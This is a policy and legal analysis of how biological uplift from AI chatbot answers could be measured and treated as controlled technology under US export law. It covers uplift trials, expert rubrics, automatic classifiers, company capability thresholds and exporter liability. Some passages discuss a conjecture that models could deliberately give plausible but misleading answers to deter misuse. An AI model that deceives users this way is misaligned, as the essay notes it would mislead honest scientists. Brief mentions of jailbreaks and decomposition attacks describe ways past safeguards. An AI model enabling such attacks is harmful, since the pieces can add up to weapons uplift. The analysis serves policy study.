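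The participants may have been wrong about what helped them. Zhang and colleagues used AI annotators to analyse the written responses. They found that access to models increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points (interval 6 to 67), but found no significant change in how often participants explained things independently. They suggest that error correction may account for more of the improvement than explanation.

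A single answer may be especially hard to test if it finds a mistake in one person's work. It may salvage weeks of that person's effort and be useless to everyone else. Researchers who gave it to a group of other people would probably measure no uplift. To test it, they would have to find people who had made the same mistake, or prepare a failed experiment for volunteers to start from.

### Wrong answers that look controlled

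*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies improvement, and an answer can also make success less likely. If a convincing but wrong reply cuts the novice's chance at one of the five steps from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance of completing all five falls from 3.1 percent to about 1.3 percent. An official might still mistake the reply for controlled technology.

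Replies that help the user and replies that hinder them can cancel out in a trial of the whole model. Suppose one reply raises the chance of completing a step from 0.5 to 0.9, and another lowers the chance for a different step from 0.5 to 0.28. The chance of finishing the whole task hardly changes, so even a huge trial would show almost no uplift, although the first reply alone would nearly double the chance of success. A company therefore can't use a null result for its model to show that a particular answer was harmless.

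Correct answers can also hinder users. Volunteers at Los Alamos told Romero-Severson and colleagues that the model's answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed the work. But an official classifying the text would probably treat the extra detail as a reason to control it.

Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that plausible but misleading answers may deter misuse better than refusals do. A determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a misleading answer may waste time following it. This is a conjecture, because their experiment compared people with and without access to models and did not assign anyone to receive false answers. A developer that adopted the tactic would also mislead honest scientists whom its system mistook for malicious users. Its logs would accumulate text that looked like controlled technical information but had negative uplift.

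A study from Amazon provides the best evidence that a model can produce expert-looking content without providing uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 people with limited technical training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. About 140 worked on the biological scenario. Experts judged that the model's instruction reached the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in 19 percent of the biology cases, and 96 percent of cases included technical instructions. Both results exceeded the researchers' thresholds, which were 10 and 70 percent. But the plans people wrote with the model's help were not materially better than plans written with a search engine.

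The second of those measures was very easy to satisfy, because a conversation counted as instructional if one of the model's replies contained a word such as "steps" or "procedure" and a word such as "gram" or "liter". A bread recipe could have qualified. An export control expert would read far more closely, but the 19 percent came from human experts, and their approval of the instruction didn't correspond to better plans either.

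### Withholding one kind of information

Researchers might still be able to use whole-model trials to classify a single answer if they work in stages. They could first find out which kinds of information produce the uplift. In a withholding trial, one group would use the complete model, a second would use the same model with one class of information filtered out, and a third would have only the internet. If 30 percent of the first group succeeded, 22 percent of the second and 10 percent of the third, the withheld class would account for 8 of the model's 20 percentage points of uplift.

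No published trial appears to have isolated the effect of one class of information. The closest may be a 2024 trial by Anthropic, which Gupta and colleagues list in a comparison of earlier studies. It had 30 experts and three groups, and used two versions of Claude 3, one with ordinary safety training and one trained only to be helpful. It found no significant uplift. Even a clear difference between the two versions would have reflected everything that safety training had taught the model to refuse, rather than one class of information.

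Another approach is to give everybody the same information. Zhang and colleagues did this on the long virology task, where both groups received the key paper and the models gave no advantage. However, the researchers didn't give the paper to the models, which had to find suitable literature themselves. The models may therefore have been less useful than they would have been to someone who pasted in the text. A later study could deliberately run the task with and without the paper and measure how much the models' advantage shrank.

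A filter also changes people's behavior, not just the information they receive. Someone who runs into refusals may rephrase the question, go back to the search engine or stop trusting the model. The first two reactions are useful evidence of how easily people can replace what the filter removed. The third makes the withheld class look more important than it is, because the person also loses help that the filter would have let through.

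Each class needs its own group, so testing ten classes with 75 people in each would take 750 people, plus those given the full model or the internet alone. The result would also be an average for the class. Even if troubleshooting advice for a certain technique mattered on average, the advice in the company's log might be wrong. Somebody would have to decide which class that answer belonged to and whether it was typical.

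### Expert rubrics

Experts could make that decision with a rubric that scores an answer on, for example, its accuracy, its completeness and the likelihood that a reader would succeed with it. Researchers would then measure the output-level uplift of several dozen harmless answers in a laboratory and check whether the answers with high scores also gave high uplift. If they did, experts could score a new answer instead of running a trial.

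Romero-Severson and colleagues want to build benchmarks from large trials that would do something similar for whole models, with simulated tasks in video and audio as well as text. No one appears to have published such a benchmark, or one for individual answers.

Gupta and colleagues have the most developed rubric. At least two technical experts and two specialists in the operations of terrorists and other violent groups scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. If two scores were too far apart, another expert joined them. The experts scored each stage as if all earlier stages had succeeded, which is the written equivalent of testing one step of the five-step task.

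The researchers in the Amazon study looked for improvement both in plans people wrote with the model from the start and in plans people first wrote without it and then revised with its help. The second comparison could be adapted to a single answer, because it compares each participant's own work before and after using the model. It would also need a group that revises without the model. The Amazon study had no such group, so any improvement included the benefit of four more hours' work.

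This rubric is uncalibrated. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ratings are "projective rather than empirically grounded", because nobody carried out the plans. The ratings also depended on who gave them. Technical experts put the model-assisted biology plans' average chance of delivering a weapon as intended at 7 percent, while operational experts put it at 25 percent, although both groups were rating the whole plan. The researchers used the lower figure but had no real outcome to show which group was closer.

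Reflection's rubric had 14 pass-or-fail indicators, which experts weighted by their importance to overall success. Reflection notes that the client can adjust the weighting. A company studying its own model may want that freedom, but in a legal test the government would have to fix the weights before anyone submitted an answer, because otherwise an exporter could choose weights that favoured its product.

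Calibration using fifty answers with 17 readers each would take 850 people, more than five times as many as the Active Site trial, plus the comparison groups. That assumes every answer has an effect as large as a rise from 50 to 90 percent. Detecting smaller effects, which are probably more common, would take many more people.

Researchers can check even a well-calibrated rubric only against harmless answers, so they would have to assume that the relationship between score and success is the same for answers about listed agents. That assumption may be reasonable for a technique that works the same way in a harmless organism. It is much less reasonable for details specific to the dangerous organism, which are what the EAR controls.

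BioTIER relies on expert consensus instead of a trial. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three tiers. The top tier covers topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, the middle covers dual-use research that verified scientists might discuss, and the bottom covers biology that a model should never refuse to explain. A separate tag marks questions about officially listed agents, so a question can mention a listed organism without going into the top tier. Marshall and colleagues describe the present boundary of high-risk knowledge as "a gradient, not a solid line".

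The tiers apply to questions, and two models could answer the same question very differently. Marshall and colleagues consider uplift studies and benchmarks like theirs complementary. Combining the two could begin with a small experiment that uses harmless equivalents of the questions to test whether answers to top-tier questions help people more than answers to middle-tier ones.

### Automatic classifiers

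A company with millions of users can't have experts score every answer. It would have to train a classifier, a program that sorts text automatically, on answers experts had already scored. The classifier would predict the rubric score, which would in turn predict uplift, so the errors would accumulate. If the classifier's output had a correlation of 0.8 with the rubric score, the rubric score had a correlation of 0.6 with uplift, and the two sets of errors were unrelated, the classifier's output would have a correlation of 0.48 with uplift.

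A recent attempt at automatic scoring did poorly even without the last link. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge what remains in a biology answer after someone edits it. The test included pairs of answers in which one version had text added or removed, so the correct direction of the score change was known in advance. When scoring all the criteria at once, three families of models got the direction right between 36 and 59 percent of the time, and none reached the 90 percent that Mahato had required to qualify.

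In a follow-up experiment, asking about one criterion at a time improved accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and using ordered categories instead of a continuous score improved it by about 11. The "uplift" in the title means a change in benchmark results, and Mahato accepts that claims about what people can do would need other evidence. The specialised classifiers that AI companies run on their products may do much better, but Mahato did not test them, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how accurate a classifier could become. Still, a company could not simply ask a general-purpose model to score its logs and present the scores as measurements.

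Wybitul proposes a less ambitious classifier that would assign each output to a subject category, such as advanced virology. The system would then check whether the user had the right credentials, such as affiliation with a recognised research institution. Wybitul's reason is that the same output can be harmful or harmless depending on who asked for it and why. This proposal is closer to existing export control than to an uplift test, because access would depend on the subject of the information and who receives it.

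Such a system would make some decomposition attacks harder, because an unverified user could not get answers in the advanced category, even to innocent-looking questions. It would not stop an attacker whose questions were all basic enough to need no credentials. In the five-step example, the questions about routine technique could be that basic, and the answers together could still provide large uplift.

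### Compilations in classification law

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. NASA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), defines a compilation as an aggregate of "pre-existing unclassified items". According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Navy told its classifiers under an earlier order to pay more attention to such compilations.

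Specialists have disagreed about whether it makes sense to classify a compilation of unclassified items. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a book chapter based on a 1992 article, argues against doing so when the compiler has added nothing of substance, because an adversary could assemble the same items. The argument rests on what the chapter calls the keystone principle, under which at least one part of a secret must stay classified when the secret is divided into parts. By this principle, if a set of unclassified facts reveals a secret, officials made a mistake by leaving all of them unclassified.

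However, the chapter accepts that a compilation may deserve classification if the compiler uses expert judgement to select items or adds critical comments. It compares this to trade secrets, where a combination of publicly known components can qualify for protection if the combination is unique and gives a competitive advantage. This is close to the earlier distinction between a chatbot that only collects published facts and one that picks the method that works.

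The chapter also argues that because releasing one unclassified item does no damage to national security, releasing any number of them does none either. This reasoning does not carry over to uplift, because two answers may each be useless alone and decisive together, like the two halves of the combination to a safe. In the five-step example, each answer alone adds 2.5 points, but the five together add far more than 12.5.

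Applying the keystone principle to that example would mean withholding at least one of the five answers. Withholding one would lower the novice's chance of finishing from 59 percent to 33 percent. But all five answers matter equally, so officials would have to choose arbitrarily. If they chose one that is ordinary laboratory teaching, every student with a legitimate question about that step would also be denied the answer.

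If officials judged the answers as a set instead, they would need to know when the set became controlled. The chapter describes a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo was unclassified but the locations of all 500 were classified. Nobody could say whether 23 locations were classified, or 498. An uplift threshold would at least give a definite answer. If the threshold for the whole set were 10 points, the novice's first two answers would be uncontrolled because their combined uplift is 7 points. Adding the third would bring the total to about 15 and make the set controlled. The company could lawfully send any two of the five answers but would need permission for a third.

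Case law offers little guidance. In a 1976 case, the Defense Department had classified an index of unclassified report titles because it thought the full list revealed the direction of military research. Someone requested the index under the Freedom of Information Act, and a federal court ordered the department to release all the unclassified entries. The department then released the whole document. The judge had not decided whether a compilation could properly be secret, but the order made the question irrelevant to that index.

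The executive order could not cover most chatbot answers, because it applies only to information that the US government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. To classify information, an authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. The EAR has no equivalent to the order's rule on compilations, so BIS would have to write one before it could treat a series of individually uncontrolled answers as controlled technology.

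BIS would also have to define which answers belong to a series. If the rule covered only one conversation, a user could avoid it by starting a new conversation after the second answer. If it covered everything an account had received, it might catch a biology student who had asked enough ordinary questions over several years. Under either rule, a user could ask one company two questions and another three, and neither company would have the whole series in its logs.

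## Where a threshold would sit and how often it would err

The thresholds of 10 and 20 percentage points in the earlier examples were arbitrary. If Congress or BIS had to choose a real one, the nearest precedents would be the capability levels at which AI companies tighten a model's biological safeguards.

### The companies' capability levels

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, describes two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 when it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to produce and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new weapons now require. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that, without the model, would have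 to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model is "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and would stop developing a Critical one until it had specified adequate safeguards.

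Neither company attaches a number to "significantly" or "meaningful". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique by ailabwatch, points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has three tiers, and the top two are the same two levels. The bottom tier is for models that offer minimal advantage over public information or minor help to experts. One of its examples is "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters". If such guidance were unpublished and peculiar to producing a listed toxin, it would be controlled technology under the EAR. The bottom tier can therefore include text that an export control official would want to license.

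Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported risk thresholds for a two-day trial of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Its threat analysis associated an uplift of 5 times or more with significant additional risk, and 2.8 times or less with acceptable risk. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy than real attempts, but kept a similar threshold to be conservative. It used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from measured uplift, and said it was uncertain about that step.

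People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, a ratio of 2.53. That was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The groups were small, so the ratio is uncertain. Even if Anthropic's 13-point margin for each average reflects only the spread of individual scores, a rough 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6.

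The trial could not have reached the 5-fold threshold because the comparison group scored 25 percent, so perfect plans from the other participants would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which may have been meant for such cases. A threshold of 2.8 also cannot be reached once the comparison group scores above 36 percent. Anyone writing a ratio into a regulation would need to know roughly how well the comparison group will score, and that changes as public tools improve.

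### What an outsider could check

Control lists often use physical parameters that are easy to verify. The Commerce Control List covers certain fermenters (vessels for growing microorganisms) that hold 20 litres or more. The exporter, the buyer and a customs officer would all get the same answer by measuring the vessel. The bird flu test needs live chickens and a laboratory, but another competent laboratory can repeat it.

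An uplift figure is harder to verify. Two honest teams could test the same model and get results on opposite sides of a threshold because they recruited different people or used different graders. An outsider checking a company's result would need the model without its safeguards, the grading rubric and new participants. Anthropic also withheld some biological thresholds and results for Opus 4 because they were sensitive, although it shared its full assessment with its outside testers.

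Even with all the data, an outsider could only form an opinion about whether help was "significant". OpenAI describes its decisions as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, so a biological result would not require one by itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in Anthropic's governance, can also request an outside review.

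Recent decisions have been close. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The outside reviewers at MCNAIR urged the company to develop new CB-2 evaluations with third parties.

A company can also rewrite its own threshold. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 to more closely fit the threat it was worried about. The blogger thezvi observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's threshold definitions had changed from simple statements to more detailed ones. Detail should make a threshold easier to check, and Anthropic publishes every change. But no outside body has to approve the new wording, and an exporter could hardly be allowed to rewrite a legal definition that way.

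### A baseline that moves

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares its models with those available in 2023. An export control rule might instead compare a model with whatever anyone can get today, including models whose weights are free to download.

Suppose 5 percent of novices can complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2023. Over three years, the best free model and one company's model both improve.

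| Year | Success with the free model | Success with the company's model | Company's uplift over 2023 tools (points) | Company's uplift over the free model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22% | 17 | 12 |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 24 | 11 |
| 3 | 30% | 38% | 33 | 8 |

With a threshold of 10 points and the free model as the baseline, the company's model is over the threshold for the first two years but falls below it in the third, even though the model is most dangerous then. With the 2023 baseline, the company's model stays over the threshold in all three years. The free model is also over the threshold from the second year on, but anyone can download it by then, so controlling the company's answers would deny an attacker only part of the help.

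Uplift measured against a fixed baseline shows how dangerous AI has become, while uplift measured against a moving baseline shows how much restricting one company would achieve. A licensing agency has good reason to care about the second, because a licence requirement burdens honest users even when it doesn't stop anyone from getting the information. But a moving baseline lets the least careful developer weaken the rule for everyone else. Once one company releases a strong model, the next company's model shows less uplift, and releasing that model reduces the uplift of the one after it.

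Company policies already allow developers to take rivals' models into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's policy also lets it argue that it adds little risk given what other developers offer. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, and the company commits to saying when the absolute risk is significant. Thezvi welcomed the August 2026 risk report's coverage of both absolute risk and the risk the company itself adds. A regulation could also require both figures, but it would still have to base the legal consequence on one of them.

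The fixed baseline also gets harder to reproduce. Researchers can block AI tools, as the Active Site organisers did, but they cannot recruit people who have never learned anything from a chatbot. They could reuse an old comparison group's results, though they would then be comparing different people under different conditions.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried a moving threshold for AI models once, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added an entry to the Commerce Control List for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It required a licence for every destination if a developer had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had not published the weights.

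BIS justified the threshold partly by uplift, reasoning that a model could give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting they would need to make chemical or biological weapons at low cost. It nevertheless set the threshold in operations, which a developer can calculate from its hardware records and an auditor can check. But the number of operations is only loosely related to the danger. A small model trained on biological data might help more with a pathogen than a very large one trained mainly to write software.

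Anthropic (2026) made a similar choice in the framework for AI legislation it proposed in June. Its obligations would apply to large companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's figure. Anthropic conceded that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a capability threshold might make sense later.

The Diffusion Rule did not control open-weight models, and it also exempted closed models no more powerful than the best open-weight one. Anyone who published a stronger open-weight model, including a foreign developer, would therefore have raised the effective threshold and loosened the American export control. Similarly, if uplift is measured against the best free model, it falls when a stronger free model is released.

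Nobody knows how well this would have worked. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, and BIS announced that month that it would rescind it. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the rule on remote access to chips, and stated there that it had never enforced it. The Diffusion Rule is therefore a precedent for writing a moving threshold into the EAR but not for applying one, because no official ever had to decide which of two models was more powerful, or what would happen to existing licences when the answer changed.

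### Foreign availability

An older part of the EAR deals with the same problem for ordinary goods. Under part 768, BIS can find that an item has "foreign availability" if non-US sources supply a comparable one in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective. BIS can then remove the control, unless the President decides that national security requires keeping it.

Part 768 applies only to items that BIS controls for national security reasons. BIS controls the listed pathogens and toxins, and the technology for producing them, mainly to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. An American company therefore could not use part 768 to remove controls on an answer about ricin by showing that a foreign chatbot gives the same answer.

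Some of the criteria would also transfer poorly to AI. Quantity matters for machine tools because a foreign factory might supply only ten a year when buyers want a thousand, but one downloadable model can supply everyone. An American open-weight model would not count as a foreign source, even though a user abroad can get it just as easily as a foreign one. Researchers running an uplift trial could include any open-weight model in the baseline, regardless of where it was made.

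The procedure may be more useful than the criteria. An uplift rule could keep its baseline fixed until BIS had examined the evidence and decided to change it, so a rival's release would not immediately decontrol anything. The President's power to keep a control in place would cover the third year in the table, when a restriction achieves less but the danger is greatest. The drawback is delay, because the best free model may change several times before BIS finishes its examination.

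### Ten answers in a million

Wherever the threshold sits, a company has to find the answers that exceed it. Suppose a chatbot receives a million biology questions, 10 of which call for controlled answers, and the company uses a filter that catches 99 percent of those answers and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. On average, the filter would catch 9.9 of the 10 but also flag about 5,000 harmless answers (0.005 × 999,990), so only about 1 flag in 500 would be correct.

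This result depends almost entirely on the false-flag rate, because harmless questions are so much more common than harmful ones. The filter's 99 percent catch rate has little effect on it.

| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Number per million questions | Share of all flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1 in 506 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1 in 52 |
| 0.005% | 50 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

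The figure of 10 in a million is an assumption, and the Law Reform Institute's trial gives no real rate to replace it. If 1,000 of the million questions called for controlled answers, about 1 in 6 of the original filter's flags would be right.

Experts could review the flags, but at two hours each, 5,010 flags would occupy about five people for a year. A company that skipped the review would have to withhold thousands of lawful answers or apply for thousands of unnecessary licences. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The same cut in the example would leave about 750 flags. Even if every flag removed was a false positive, only about 1 in 76 of the remaining flags would be correct.

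The filter flags about 505 harmless answers for each controlled one it catches, but it is still worth using if missing a controlled answer does more than 505 times as much harm as withholding a harmless one. A difference that large is easy to believe for an answer that makes a pandemic more likely. It is much harder to believe for a routine detail about a listed toxin that hospitals handle every week, though the EAR may control both.

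The last few catches also add many more false flags each than the average catch. Suppose a looser setting of the same filter catches 95 percent of controlled answers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Moving to the stricter setting catches 0.4 more controlled answers per million questions and adds about 4,000 false flags, or 10,000 for each extra catch. A regulator who required the filter to catch 99 percent would be accepting that ratio, perhaps without having calculated it.

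Measuring the uplift of each answer directly would not avoid the problem. Suppose researchers test 1,000 answers, of which 10 raise the success rate from 10 to 30 percent and 990 have no effect. With 50 people in each group, about 47 of the useless answers would exceed a threshold of 10 percentage points by chance. About 9 of the useful ones would also exceed it, so only about 1 in 6 of the answers classed as controlled would be useful.

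### Screening preprints and classifying exports

Two exercises from 2026 give some idea of what automatic screening can do now. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for sensitive content on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of listed agents, certain techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361 papers. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored each of the 1,000 most recent three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria.

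The model gave 232 of the 1,000 papers an average score of at least 3 on one or more criteria. Of these, 114 met a criterion for dual-use research of concern, the US government's term for life science research that someone could directly misuse. A criterion for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential was met by 142, and 53 met one of the researchers' own criteria, such as the presence of quantitative parameters. These groups overlap, and 13 papers scored high in all three.

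These numbers do not show how many of the papers were dangerous. The researchers had no large-scale human check, so the share of correct flags is unknown, and the model was not given the methods sections, where the useful detail usually is. As a control, they scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected, and the scores averaged close to zero. This suggests the method can distinguish pathogen research from other biology, but the control did not test the much harder task of distinguishing dangerous pathogen research from the ordinary kind.

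The scores were also unstable. When the researchers compared GPT-4.1's repeated scores, agreement was below 0.80 on all 17 criteria, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0.80 is the usual standard for reliable conclusions. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the screened papers an average score about a sixth as high, so the number of flags would depend heavily on which model a regulator chose. The paper also labels several criteria differently in its charts and its reliability results, which makes it hard to tell exactly what the models were scoring.

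All 232 flags would be false positives for export control, because a preprint on an open website is published information. A filter that recognises dangerous subjects would also need to recognise published information before it could identify controlled technology.

The other exercise tested classification itself. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 some example items and asked which entry on the Commerce Control List covered each. The model's only special software was a tool for looking up federal regulations. Claude used the list together with the definitions in part 772, converted units correctly, and identified an Nvidia processor board from a photograph and a lithography machine from its name.

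The institute called the results promising but gave no accuracy rate, because it had asked only a few questions and judged the answers qualitatively. Some questions were too easy. In one, according to the model's answer, the parameters in the description matched the thresholds in a particular entry. In a real request, the model would have to find those details in data sheets and letters. The model also classified a distinct item each time, whereas a chatbot's answer is a passage of text that may mix controlled technology, general science and errors.

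The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says no classification errors are acceptable. It adds that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so using a model with human review would save no labour, and the model would have to be at least as reliable as a licensing officer. This may be too pessimistic about effort, since an officer can read a cited entry faster than search the whole list. But an officer who reads only the cited entry could miss one that fits better.

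Officers presumably make mistakes too, so matching their error rate is a more realistic standard than making no errors. That standard may still be too low for a chatbot. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would be excellent for an office that classifies a few thousand items a year, but in a million chatbot answers it would mean 100 errors, ten times the number of controlled answers in the example.

### When the interval spans the threshold

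Suppose researchers test one answer in a well-run trial. Of 150 people without the answer, 15 complete the task, and of 150 people with it, 33 do. The uplift is 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 20. The answer almost certainly helps, but the trial doesn't show whether the uplift exceeds a threshold of 10 points.

Suppose the best estimate of uplift is above the threshold but its interval extends below it. The model's output would be controlled if the law went by the best estimate, or if the exporter had to show that the whole interval lay below the threshold. It would be uncontrolled if the government had to show that the whole interval lay above the threshold. The choice among these rules can matter more than the choice of threshold. The Active Site trial's interval ran from −10 to +7 points, so even if the exporter had the burden of proof, the models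 of 2025 would be uncontrolled under a 10-point threshold. Under a 5-point threshold, the exporter would fail to meet that burden.

AI companies put the burden of proof on themselves, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 when it "could no longer confidently rule out" dangerous uplift. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. A government that applied the same rule would be restricting what other people may say to each other, rather than its own product, on evidence that did not show the information to be dangerous. The executive order on classified information bars classification when there is significant doubt about the need for it.

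The choice of rule also affects how large a trial a company will want to run. If the government has to prove that the whole interval is above the threshold, a company benefits from small, noisy trials, because a wide interval keeps its answers uncontrolled. If the company has to prove that the interval is below the threshold, it has a reason to pay for a large trial. But with the success rates above, narrowing the interval to 2 percentage points on either side would take about 2,500 people per group. A university or small developer could not afford that for one answer, and would have to treat the answer as controlled.

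The right burden of proof probably depends on the consequence. If officials knew nothing else about the answer, the trial above would imply about a 68 percent chance that its true uplift exceeds 10 points. That might satisfy a civil standard of "more likely than not", but it could not support a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. After *Roth*, a conviction also requires proof that the exporter knew the conduct was unlawful, and a company that had seen only an inconclusive trial could reasonably say it did not know.

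Lawmakers could set two cutoffs instead of one, as Anthropic did for its tests of whether a model can complete long virology tasks by itself. A score below 50 percent ruled out the concerning capability, a score above 80 percent counted as reaching it, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task and 72 percent on the other. In an export rule, an answer in the middle zone might need a licence from the date of the result, with no penalty for having sent it earlier. That would be fairer to exporters than a single cutoff, but someone would have to pay for the further evaluation, and without it an answer could stay in the middle zone indefinitely.

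## Who exports a model's answer, and when access counts as a release

If a trial put the answer in the opening example clearly above the threshold, the company would know that the text was controlled, but not yet whether it had broken the law. An unlicensed export also requires an exporter, a recipient whose nationality or location makes a licence necessary, and an act that sends the information abroad or releases it to a foreign person.

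### The company as exporter

The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority "to determine and control the sending of items" out of the country. Just Security gives two ordinary examples. Boeing is the exporter when it ships aircraft parts to a foreign buyer, and when an engineer emails drawings to an overseas factory, the exporter is the engineer or the engineer's employer. The ITAR doesn't define the term but uses it in much the same sense.

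When a foreign user asks a chatbot for information, the company's software writes the answer and the user receives it, so the user can't be the exporter. Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that developed and deployed the model, since it decides who gets an account and what the safeguards block. The company also built the system that wrote the text, and it had at least as much control over where the text went as anyone else in the United States. This weakens an objection the company could make, that it did not "determine" the sending of a text none of its staff had seen.

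This conclusion is less secure when several companies are involved, and Just Security limits it to closed models whose developer also deploys them. Suppose an American start-up sells a laboratory assistant that runs on another company's model. The start-up chooses the customers and the model's developer chooses most of the safeguards, so both have some control over which answers reach which customers. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, no company sends the answer. An American who did this and emailed the result to a friend in Russia would be the exporter, as Roth was when he carried his files to China. The exporter can therefore differ even when the text provides the same uplift.

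### Strict liability and the unknown recipient

Civil export violations carry strict liability, so the government has to show that an unlicensed export took place, but not that the exporter knew about it or was careless. Just Security points out that a developer could still be liable even if a user tricked the model with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its safeguards. In criminal cases, prosecutors must also prove that the violation was wilful.

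Even a very good filter would leave a company with some violations. In the earlier example, 10 in every million answers were controlled, and the filter caught 99 percent of them. Over 100 million questions, it would miss about 10 of the 1,000 controlled answers. If a third of those 10 went to people who needed a licence, the company would have committed about three violations, however carefully it had built the filter. Just Security calls a zero-failure standard unachievable and suggests strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest.

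Strict liability also fits poorly with uplift measurement, because a chatbot replies in seconds and a trial takes weeks. If a trial later put an answer above the threshold, the company would have exported controlled information before anyone could have known it was controlled. To be fair to exporters, an uplift rule would have to apply only from the date of the trial's result, or depend on a score that the company could calculate before sending the answer.

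BIS can also make a rule depend on what the exporter knows. Its November 2026 rule on chips in data centres applies only when the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A similar condition for model outputs would protect a company that had no reason to suspect an answer was controlled.

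A company may find it harder to determine who received an answer than what the answer contained. An internet address suggests where a user is, unless the user disguises it, but it doesn't show citizenship. A user in Ohio could be an American, a Canadian or an Iranian with a student visa, and the deemed export rule treats these people differently. The company could ask users for their citizenship, but the answers would be least reliable from the people it most needs to identify, because they have the most reason to lie.

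The problem is much smaller inside an AI company, because an employer can establish its employees' nationality. Just Security recommends technology control plans like those in universities, with logs of how staff use internal models, personnel screening and regular audits. Such plans would not work for users of a public chatbot, who typically provide little more than an email address and a payment card.

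### What counts as a release

The law treats a user abroad differently from a foreign user in the United States. Sending technology out of the country is an export, and under the ITAR it can be an export even if nobody opens the file, as in Roth's case. Within the United States, sharing technology counts as an export only if it is released to a foreign person.

A 2016 BIS rule explains what counts as a release. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, cites the rule for two points: briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is "potential access" to technology. For example, drawings in an unlocked cabinet have not been released to a foreign visitor who only walks past it.

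By this standard, any technology in the answer in the company's log was released when the text appeared on the user's screen. The model is a harder case, because the user only sends a prompt and reads a reply, and never sees the weights or source code. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the position that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a different position about two AI models.

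### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, an executive order had created a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

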